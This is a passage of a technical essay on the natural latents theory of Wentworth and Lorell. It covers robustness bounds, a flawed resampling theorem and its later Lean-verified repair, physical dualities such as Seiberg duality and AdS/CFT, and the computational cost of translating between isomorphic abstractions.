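To see why, suppose Bob encodes her latent with a code designed for Alice's probabilities. Given X₁, a value that Alice expects with probability p takes about log₂ (1/p) bits. These lengths are never negative, and no outcome is more than c times as likely for Bob as for Alice, so his average length is at most c times hers. The best code for his own probabilities can only be shorter. If r bounds Alice's redundancy errors in her own model and m is the mediation error of Bob's latent in his, then

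H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ m + 2cr.

If all their probabilities agree to within 10 per cent, c is at most 1.1 and the bound hardly changes. In the original communication-line example, c is about 2⁵⁰. Multiplying Alice's billionth of a bit by 2⁵⁰ gives about a million bits, which matches the translation's actual error.

### Proposed repairs

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests three ways to repair the theory. One uses resampling, which replaces a variable with a fresh random draw from its probability distribution given other variables. This repair calls for caution because a later theorem about resampling turned out to be false.

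That theorem appeared in August 2025 in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling conserves redundancy approximately*. They started with a latent Λ that approximately met both stochastic redundancy conditions, then sampled a new latent Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X₂. X₁ adds nothing to what X₂ reveals about Λ′, so one condition holds exactly. They argued that the other condition would still hold approximately because Λ contained only information that both observables had. That conclusion is not always true under the KL-based errors they used.

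The repairs depend on resampling to different degrees:

- **Another measure of closeness.** We could require the agents' predictions to be close in some sense other than KL divergence. This doesn't involve resampling, and the bound on probability ratios is an example. The post is reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits well with information theory and thermodynamics.
- **A single distribution.** We could assume that the environment has one true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are approximately natural over it. This restores the theorem's premise without resampling, but neither agent can observe the whole distribution directly.
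- **Robust latents.** We could require agents to use a latent made by resampling each observable given all the others. This procedure resamples the observables, while the false theorem resampled the latent.

In the communication-line example, Alice's resampled latent almost always contains the message, while Bob's almost always contains random noise, so the contents still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any particular value of the latent implies for the data.

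A 9 July addition to the post extends this agreement to other distributions, with a bound that gets worse as the number of observables grows. The chain rule for KL divergence is enough to prove a bound of this kind. With n observables, resampling each one adds at most the original divergence again, so the total is at most n + 1 times the original. For two observables and an original divergence of 50 bits, the total is at most 150 bits. This argument doesn't depend on the false theorem.

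The repair also works only if resampled latents are nearly as natural as the best ones available. The chain-rule argument doesn't show this, and the failure of the 2025 theorem suggests that resampling can add more error than one would expect.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell had needed the false theorem for a larger result. They had offered a bounty for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. In August 2025 they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

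They first resampled the latent to make one redundancy condition exact. They then considered Pareto-optimal latents, for which no change can reduce one error without increasing another. If such a latent also met one redundancy condition exactly, they could merge all its values that led to the same predictions about an observable. The merged latent would be a function of the data, like the block label in the exact case.

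Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to work on the bounty and studied the proof hoping to improve its bound. After about 20 hours, they found the mistake in the resampling step. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples to show that resampling can multiply the approximation error by an arbitrarily large factor (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026).

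In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (end of October 2025), Lorell proved a version of the resampling theorem that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and never exceeds 1 bit. The new proof didn't repair the original, which used KL divergence.

Gillen and Harwood still thought the larger result was true. They searched numerically for distributions on which deterministic latents do much worse than stochastic ones. With two values for each variable, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values per observable, the maximum ratio was about 1.79, after they excluded cases where the search got stuck. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question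 within a year or two.

It took about seven months to get a proof. In August 2026, after roughly a month of work with large language models, Lorell had a complete one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. It guarantees that some function of the data has mediation and redundancy errors that add up to at most C times the total stochastic errors of any latent, where C is the same for every distribution.

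Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Follow-up work reduced this to 698 and then to 96. Another Lean proof showed that C can't be smaller than about 1.948, so the worst case is slightly worse than any that Gillen and Harwood found. A further Lean proof extended the theorem to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

#### What the constant means

The size of C matters because every distribution has a trivial deterministic latent, a constant, whose total error equals the information that the observables share. With C = 96, the theorem improves on the constant only if a stochastic latent's total error is less than 1/96 of that information. For the Gaussian readings with correlation 0.9, the smallest total stochastic error is 0.55 bits. If we round the readings finely, the theorem's bound on a deterministic latent's errors is about 53 bits, while the constant's total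 error is only 1.20 bits. If the best value of C is close to 2, the theorem would be informative for much noisier data.

The theorem also limits only the total error. A stronger version, requiring the deterministic latent to leave no more dependence unexplained than the stochastic one does, is false. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit, and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A stochastic latent could record X₁ with probability 1 per cent and otherwise stay blank. This explains 1 per cent of the dependence, with a redundancy error of 0.0008 bits. A deterministic latent is either a constant, which explains none of the dependence, or some other function of the data, which has a total redundancy error of at least 0.08 bits, 100 times as much. Making the stochastic latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit.

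For gauge theories, the theorem provides the approximate conversion that was missing earlier. If a stochastic natural latent with gauge-variant content has a small enough total error, a good deterministic latent also exists, and it is gauge-invariant because it is a function of gauge-invariant data. The theorem establishes only that this deterministic latent exists, not that it carries the same information as the stochastic one.

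The error in the 2025 proof does not affect the uniqueness theorem for deterministic latents. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives uniqueness directly from the lemma that a mediator determines every redundant variable, and the lemma's proof uses ordinary rules of entropy without resampling.

### Dualities that hold only in a limit

Many physical theories match only in part of their range. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg proposed a duality between certain supersymmetric gauge theories, which resemble the theory of the strong nuclear force but pair each kind of particle with a partner. One theory has the gauge group SU(N) and F kinds of quark, called flavours. Its dual has the gauge group SU(F − N), the same number of flavours, and some extra particles that the gauge force doesn't affect.

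If N is 5 and F is 8, for example, the dual has the gauge group SU(3). The first theory has 24 kinds of gluon, the particles that carry the force, and the dual has 8. The two theories make different predictions at high energies, but their predictions converge as the energy decreases, or equivalently as the distance increases.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can cover descriptions that agree only in the low-energy limit, because it lets Alice and Bob disagree about data outside X₁ and X₂. If they restrict X₁ and X₂ to measurements in that limit, they make the same predictions about them and the theorem applies.

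Suppose Alice uses an SU(5) theory and thinks it is equally likely to have 8 or 9 flavours. Bob uses the dual theory, so he thinks the gauge group is SU(3) with 8 flavours or SU(4) with 9. Two laboratories each measure how quickly the correlations of a meson, a particle made of a quark and an antiquark, weaken with distance. In Alice's theory, the correlations at distance x fall as 1/x raised to the power 6(1 − N/F), where N is 5 and F is the number of flavours. The power is 2.25 for 8 flavours and about 2.67 for 9.

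Bob predicts the same powers, although in his theory the matching particle is one of the extra ones, not one made of quarks. If the laboratories measure accurately enough to distinguish the two powers, each result determines which case holds, and nothing else links the results. Alice's number of flavours and Bob's gauge group are then isomorphic natural latents, each with an entropy of 1 bit, and her "8 flavours" and his "SU(3)" label the same event.

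This example also shows how duality differs from gauge redundancy. Alice's and Bob's theories have different gauge groups, so their gauge transformations don't correspond to each other. Only gauge-invariant quantities match across the duality, and these are the only quantities the laboratories can record.

#### Measurements outside the limit

Real experiments run at energies above zero, where Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly, so the bound on probability ratios becomes relevant. Suppose that, whatever the earlier readings were, Bob's probability for the next one is never more than 0.1 per cent above Alice's. After 100 readings, c is at most 1.001¹⁰⁰, or about 1.1, and her latent translates almost as well as in the zero-energy limit. After 10,000 readings, the bound on c is about 22,000, and the guarantee may be worthless.

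Collecting more data therefore usually makes a shared parameter easier to determine from each batch, which reduces the redundancy errors, but it also amplifies small differences between the theories until they become detectable. Lowering the energy reduces these differences directly. Recording less detail can also help, since combining outcomes never increases the largest ratio between the agents' probabilities.

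Newtonian gravity and general relativity are not duals, but they also agree in a limit. Their predictions for the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit differ by about 43 seconds of arc per century, or about 4 over ten years, which is far too small to detect with a few dozen naked-eye observations. For two batches of such observations, the theories have nearly the same natural latents. If the batches instead contain a century of precise telescope observations, the predictions clearly differ and the theorem no longer applies.

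Alice and Bob have to restrict their data even though high-energy events are rare. As with the communication line, suppose both laboratories would record the same million random bits during a rare high-energy burst. Alice's theory gives the burst a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and Bob's gives it 1 in 10,000. Their predictions for the full data would be less than 0.004 bits apart, but a constant would be a natural latent only under Alice's theory. They can recover the match by leaving out the burst detectors or discarding the runs in which a burst occurs.

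With this restriction, the match covers only low-energy data. Alice's count of 24 gluons and Bob's count of 8 are not two descriptions of one fact, because a sufficiently energetic experiment would show that at least one count is wrong. In T-duality, by contrast, no experiment with strings could decide between the two radii.

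## What if a translation exists but is too costly to compute?

Some of the translations so far take a single step of arithmetic. Bob gets his radius by dividing 1 by Alice's, and he gets his gauge group by subtracting 5 from her number of flavours. The uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that every translation will be this quick. The condition H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) = 0 means that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, which is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, and it doesn't limit how long an output takes to compute.

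The code examples and the rule for translating by simulation below are deductions from the definitions and from standard facts in cryptography.

### A translation that is easy in one direction

A one-way permutation shuffles a set of strings so that computing the new string from the old one is efficient, but recovering the old one is not. "Efficient" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.

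One candidate uses remainders. Alice's latent is a number x, and Bob's latent y is the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 11:

| Alice's x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob's y** | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Every number from 1 to 10 appears once in the second row, so x and y determine each other. Suppose two observables each record x, along with their own unrelated noise. Then x and y are both natural latents, and they are isomorphic.

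Bob can translate these ten values with a lookup table. But suppose Alice and Bob replace 11 with a 600-digit prime, and 2 with a base that still gives every nonzero remainder once. Alice can compute y from x by repeated squaring, in at most about 4,000 multiplications. Bob has to recover the exponent x from the remainder y, and no published method lets an ordinary computer do this for a well-chosen prime of that size. A lookup table would need about 10⁶⁰⁰ entries. Both conditional entropies are still exactly zero, because x and y still determine each other.

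Finding x is believed to be hard, but no one has proved it. A proof that one-way permutations exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The difficulty also depends on the type of computer. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find x quickly, so cryptographers have developed other codes that they expect to resist such machines.

Bob can still learn a little about x. If he raises y to the power (p − 1)/2 and divides by the prime p, the remainder is 1 if x is even and p − 1 if x is odd. He can also do arithmetic on x without knowing it, because squaring y doubles x. In the small table, y is 8 when x is 3. Squaring 8 gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 9, and y is 9 when x is 6.

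### When the data are still available

Bob has to invert the permutation only if y is all he has. If he has an observable that records x, he can read Alice's latent directly. The difficulty of inverting it matters if, for example, Alice sends him the value of her latent without the data, or if he kept his latent but not the data.

Having the data doesn't always help, because the redundancy condition ignores computing time too. If both observables record y instead of x, each still determines x, so x remains a natural latent. But Alice can't feasibly compute x, her own latent, from the data.

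| What the observables record | Computing x from the data | Computing y from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Both record x | Easy | Easy |
| Both record y | Hard | Easy |
| X₁ records x and X₂ records y | Easy from X₁, hard from X₂ | Easy from either |

Both x and y are natural latents in all three rows. Where the data record x, Alice and Bob could also build a partial dictionary by noting which values of x and y occur together. It would cover the values they had seen, but almost none of the 10⁶⁰⁰ others.

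### The AdS/CFT dictionary

The AdS/CFT dictionary, which maps between a theory of gravity in the bulk and a quantum theory on the boundary, may be a translation of this kind. In *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality*, Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani (2019) argue that either the dictionary takes exponentially long to compute in some cases, or a quantum computer can't efficiently simulate quantum gravity. The second possibility would refute the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that quantum computers can efficiently simulate every physical process.

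Their argument begins with a puzzle about wormholes. In general relativity, a wormhole can connect two sides of a black hole, and its volume grows steadily for an extremely long time. Local measurements on the boundary settle down quickly, so the boundary counterpart of the volume can't be a local observable, as *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (2025) explains. Leonard Susskind proposed that the counterpart is the complexity of the boundary state, which is the smallest number of basic quantum operations needed to prepare that state from a simple starting state.

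The argument works for any boundary counterpart of the volume, whether or not Susskind is right. Bouland and colleagues model the boundary as n qubits, where n is the entropy of the black hole:

1. Start with a boundary state that corresponds to a wormhole of zero volume, and let it evolve. From time to time, apply a "shock", a random operation on one qubit. A small number of shocks leaves the shape of the wormhole roughly intact. With four possible operations each time, 50 shocks can form about 10³⁰ patterns.
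2. Anyone who knew the pattern could run the evolution backwards to find out how long it had lasted. Without the pattern, Bouland and colleagues conjecture, the states are pseudorandom, so no efficient test can tell them from completely random states. It follows that no efficient test can tell a state that evolved for a time of about n² from one that evolved for about n³.
3. In the bulk, these two states have wormholes of very different volumes, which are easy to tell apart. A computer could simulate a chain of observers inside the wormhole and check which of them can signal to one another before they hit the singularity. No single observer could collect all the results, but the computer can combine them.
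4. If the dictionary and the simulation were both efficient, a quantum computer could translate a boundary state into the bulk and estimate the volume. That would be an efficient test of the kind ruled out in step 2, so the dictionary and the simulation can't both be efficient.

Suppose Alice simulates the interior twice and records each time whether the wormhole is short or long. The answer is a natural latent over her two records, with 1 bit of entropy if the two cases are equally likely. Bob has copies of the boundary state, and enough copies determine Alice's bit, so a translation exists. If the dictionary is the part that is hard to compute, Bob can't carry out the translation in any reasonable time.

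The pseudorandomness in step 2 most needs proof. Bouland and colleagues prove it for a toy model in which a random shuffling of bit strings represents the black hole, and the tester can run the shuffle forwards or backwards but can't inspect how it works. They also sketch a proof for a quantum version, where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of shocks.

A real tester might know the laws governing the boundary and could measure the state's energy, which reveals something about the shocks. They reply that this attack would need more than nT copies of the state, where T is the evolution time, while estimating the volume needs at most about T copies. They add that a rigorous proof for known laws is beyond current methods, because it would amount to separating P from NP.

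#### Susskind's reply

Susskind accepted that the dictionary is very complex but argued that the Church–Turing thesis also needs to change. In *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (Susskind, 2020), he considers the problem of telling whether a state's complexity is growing at the normal rate. From outside the black hole, this should take exponentially long. But abnormal growth leaves a shock wave just behind the horizon, and an observer who jumps in can detect the shock wave almost at once.

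The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought there must be a mistake in this reasoning, because it seems to let a physical process solve a problem that no quantum computer can solve efficiently. Susskind answers that the observer can't send the result back out, so he restricts the thesis to systems that can still communicate with the boundary.

Physicists know of teleportation protocols that can probe the inside of a wormhole from outside. If one of them could retrieve the answer efficiently, even the restricted thesis would fail. Susskind predicts that any such retrieval would take exponentially long.

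His reply doesn't make Bob's translation any easier to compute. Susskind says a description of the interior in terms of the boundary may well exist, but that trying to find it explicitly is "probably doomed" because it would need exponential resources. The horizon explains why a fact that is easy to discover inside can be hard to compute outside.

#### Work since 2020

The difficulty may not be limited to black holes. In *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary*, Akers, Bouland and colleagues (2024) distinguish two tasks: carrying out a given bulk operation by acting on the boundary state, and working out the shape of an unknown bulk from copies of the boundary state. In toy models, they construct boundary states for any two bulk geometries, even if neither contains a black hole, such that no efficient quantum algorithm can tell the states apart, provided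 there are one-way functions that quantum computers can't efficiently invert.

Akers and colleagues compare the first task to homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with data they can't read. Bob does a simple version of this when he doubles Alice's x by squaring his y. Akers and colleagues caution that their toy states may lack other properties of real boundary states.

For the task of carrying out bulk operations, the leading proposal is the python's lunch conjecture, which predicts from the geometry where the cost becomes exponential. The name refers to a wide bulge between two narrow throats. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Python's Lunch hidden in the entanglement shadow*, give the classical cost of decoding information from behind the outer throat as roughly

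C₀ · exp[(area of bulge − area of throat)/8G],

where G is Newton's constant and C₀ grows only modestly. If the areas differ by 800G, the exponential factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Jiang and Liu also prove that if the cost for a point exceeds a certain bound, the point lies in a region that measurements of entanglement between parts of the boundary don't reach, except in one special type of geometry.

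In *Black holes as black boxes* (November 2026), Waddell and Xu proved a lower bound for a simple model of this decoding problem. The encoding circuit ends by forcing m qubits to a fixed outcome. The decoder receives one copy of the encoded state and can run the circuit forwards or backwards, but can't look inside it. To recover a single bit with probability 2/3, the decoder needs at least 2^(m/2)/51 runs, which is about 22 trillion for m = 100. The best known method matches this bound up to a constant factor.

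Waddell and Xu stress that this bound doesn't apply to someone who knows how the circuit works. An important family of toy models, built from stabilizer circuits, can be decoded efficiently by using their structure. A translation that seems infeasible to an outsider may therefore be quick to compute for someone who knows how the code was made.

*Pseudorandom Dynamics in the SYK Model and Cryptographic Censorship in JT Gravity* (Golmohammadi, 2026) applies similar ideas to a concrete boundary theory, the SYK model of many particles with random interactions. If this model's evolution is hard to distinguish from a random one, as conjectured, then the interior's length grows steadily while an algorithm that learns only simple boundary correlations keeps predicting a length within a bounded error of the starting value.

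A short formula in the dictionary doesn't guarantee a quick calculation either. *Learning with errors may remain hard against quantum holographic attacks* (2025) points out that the formula relating boundary entanglement to bulk area looks simple, but its inputs may be very hard to find.

### Counting only usable information

Since ordinary entropy ignores computing time, one might try to rebuild the natural latent conditions on a measure that doesn't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on which predictors an agent can use. If V is that set of predictors, the usable information that Z provides about Y is

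I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V is the lowest average number of bits of uncertainty that any predictor in V can achieve, without Z in the first term and with it in the second.

The arrow's direction matters because, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, the usable information from Z to Y can differ from the usable information from Y to Z. If V contains only efficient predictors, x provides all the information about y, but not the reverse. If no efficient method can find x from y with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, and Bob can efficiently sample from his own predictions, then he still has at least 80 bits of uncertainty about x.

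Computation can also create usable information. If someone else takes the time to invert y and gives Bob the result, Bob can use information about x that he couldn't use before. In Shannon's theory he has learned nothing, because x is a function of y.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate the random part of data from the part that a computationally limited observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. Epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. One can estimate it roughly by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between the curve of its error over time and the curve's final level.

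Their examples include Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on or off. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by applying the rules step by step. A limited observer does better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as small shapes that travel across the grid. So two observers of the same data may find different concepts useful if one can compute more than the other. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn, but two observers who learn equal amounts might learn different things.

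### Short programs that run for too long

Another version of the theorem replaces probabilities with computer programs. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners who look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. The puzzle is how they agree on what counts as the same kind of drink.

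The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(A) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string A, and K(A|B) is the length of the shortest program that outputs A when given B. Each drink is a string of data, and a natural latent Λ is a string that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: Λ, together with a separate string of details for each drink, is close to the shortest possible description of all the drinks.
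- Redundancy: for each drink, Λ and a string of details are close to the shortest possible description of that drink alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the customer and the bartender each find such a string, a short program can compute either string from the other. The program's length is at most a constant multiple of the errors in the two conditions plus the logarithm of the complexity of the data.

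Bob could find x with a few lines of code that try every exponent until one gives y, though the program could run for a very long time. K(x|y) is therefore tiny, apart from the bits needed to specify the prime and the base. So x and y count as nearly the same under this version of the theorem, as they do under the probabilistic version.

One of the post's examples, recovering a shortest program from its output, takes even longer. The post's method is to run all programs of the right length until the kth one halts with the right output, where k is a number stored in advance. If the length is 300 bits, there are about 10⁹⁰ programs to run, and no computable formula gives a general limit on how long they take.

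A commenter on the post asked whether the result carries over to versions of Kolmogorov complexity that can be computed efficiently. One obstacle is the chain rule, which the proof uses repeatedly. Under this rule, describing A and then describing B given A takes about as many bits as describing both together. The rule can fail when programs have a time limit. Suppose x has 2,000 bits, and y is quick to compute from x but x is hard to compute from y. Describing the pair (x, y) takes about 2,000 bits. Describing y alone also takes about 2,000 bits, and a quick program that computes x from y would add many more.

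### What would a bounded theorem need?

Under two further conditions, the original theorem does provide an efficient translation. Suppose Bob knows the value of his latent and wants Alice's. He can use his own model to simulate a value of X₁ that is consistent with his latent, then compute Alice's latent from the simulated data in the same way she would compute it from real data. The lemma guarantees that he will get the right answer, because every value of X₁ that is possible given his latent leads to the same value of hers. This translation is efficient if:

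- Bob can efficiently simulate an observable from his latent.
- Anyone can efficiently compute Alice's latent from that observable.

The method also works when Bob's latent only nearly determines Alice's. If 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain on average, the simulated answer is wrong at most 8 per cent of the time.

So if a translation is intractable, at least one of these two conditions must fail for each observable. When both observables record x, Bob can't simulate them from y without inverting the permutation. When they record y, he can simulate them easily, but computing x from them is hard. A translation in both directions also requires that Alice can simulate an observable from her latent and that Bob's latent can be computed efficiently from that observable.

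A theorem about computationally bounded agents also needs a suitable definition of agreement between them. Alice and Bob can only run efficient tests, but the ordinary natural latent conditions require more than that no such test can tell their predictions apart. Suppose the data are 2,000 bits, with the first half in X₁ and the second half in X₂. Alice believes that a pseudorandom generator produced all of them from a random 256-bit seed, and Bob believes that they are 2,000 independent coin tosses.

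If each half is enough to determine the 256-bit seed in principle, the seed is a natural latent for Alice. Bob's natural latent is a constant. If Alice is right, the KL divergence between their predictions is 1,744 bits, yet no efficient test of the data could show Bob that he is wrong. As Finzi and colleagues note, the output of a strong generator looks random to any efficient observer without the seed.

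One proposal would be to use only usable information in the mediation and redundancy conditions. In the seed example, a constant then works for both agents, because neither half of the data helps anyone efficiently predict the other. For the one-way permutation, only one of the two strings qualifies in each case:

| What the observables record | Does x qualify? | Does y qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Both record x | Yes | No, because it can't be used to predict either observable |
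| Both record y | No, because nobody can efficiently compute it from the data | Yes |
| X₁ records x and X₂ records y | No, because nobody can efficiently compute it from X₂ | Yes |

These examples don't establish a general theorem. The usual proof fails because usable information doesn't obey the chain rule, so a bounded version would need a different proof or stronger assumptions. The modified conditions avoid the hard translation by disqualifying one of the latents, so they would not help an agent who already uses that latent.

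### Are these different abstractions in practice?

A critic might say that if Bob can never compute x from y, he and Alice have different abstractions for every practical purpose. Suppose Alice's x is a position along a road, and the permutation is hard to invert. Alice can see at once which half of the road the position is in, but Bob can't do better than guess from y alone. If they need to coordinate, knowing that a translation exists won't help Bob.

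An obvious reply is that the difficulty of computing a translation affects how people can use a description, but not what it describes. In the small table, "x = 3" and "y = 8" are true of exactly the same data, and the same holds for any matching pair of values when the prime has 600 digits. If someone gives Bob a value for x, he can check in a fraction of a second whether it matches his y, even though he can't find the matching x himself.

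The critic's standard is also a poor definition of "same abstraction". Sameness should work in both directions, but here the translation is easy only from Alice to Bob. Sameness would also depend on the available technology. If someone built a large enough quantum computer, Bob could compute x from y, but the information in each latent about the data would not have changed.

However, the critic is right about communication. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when agents with different concepts can understand each other, and a translation that takes longer than the age of the universe to compute doesn't help those agents. Their theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but to use it the agents need something more, such as the two conditions for simulation.

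The reply is more convincing for rival physical theories. Whether two duals describe the same world can't depend on how fast someone can compute the dictionary between them. If the AdS/CFT dictionary takes exponentially long to compute, physicists will have trouble using the boundary to learn about the interior of a black hole, but the computation time isn't evidence either way about whether the two sides of the duality describe the same thing.
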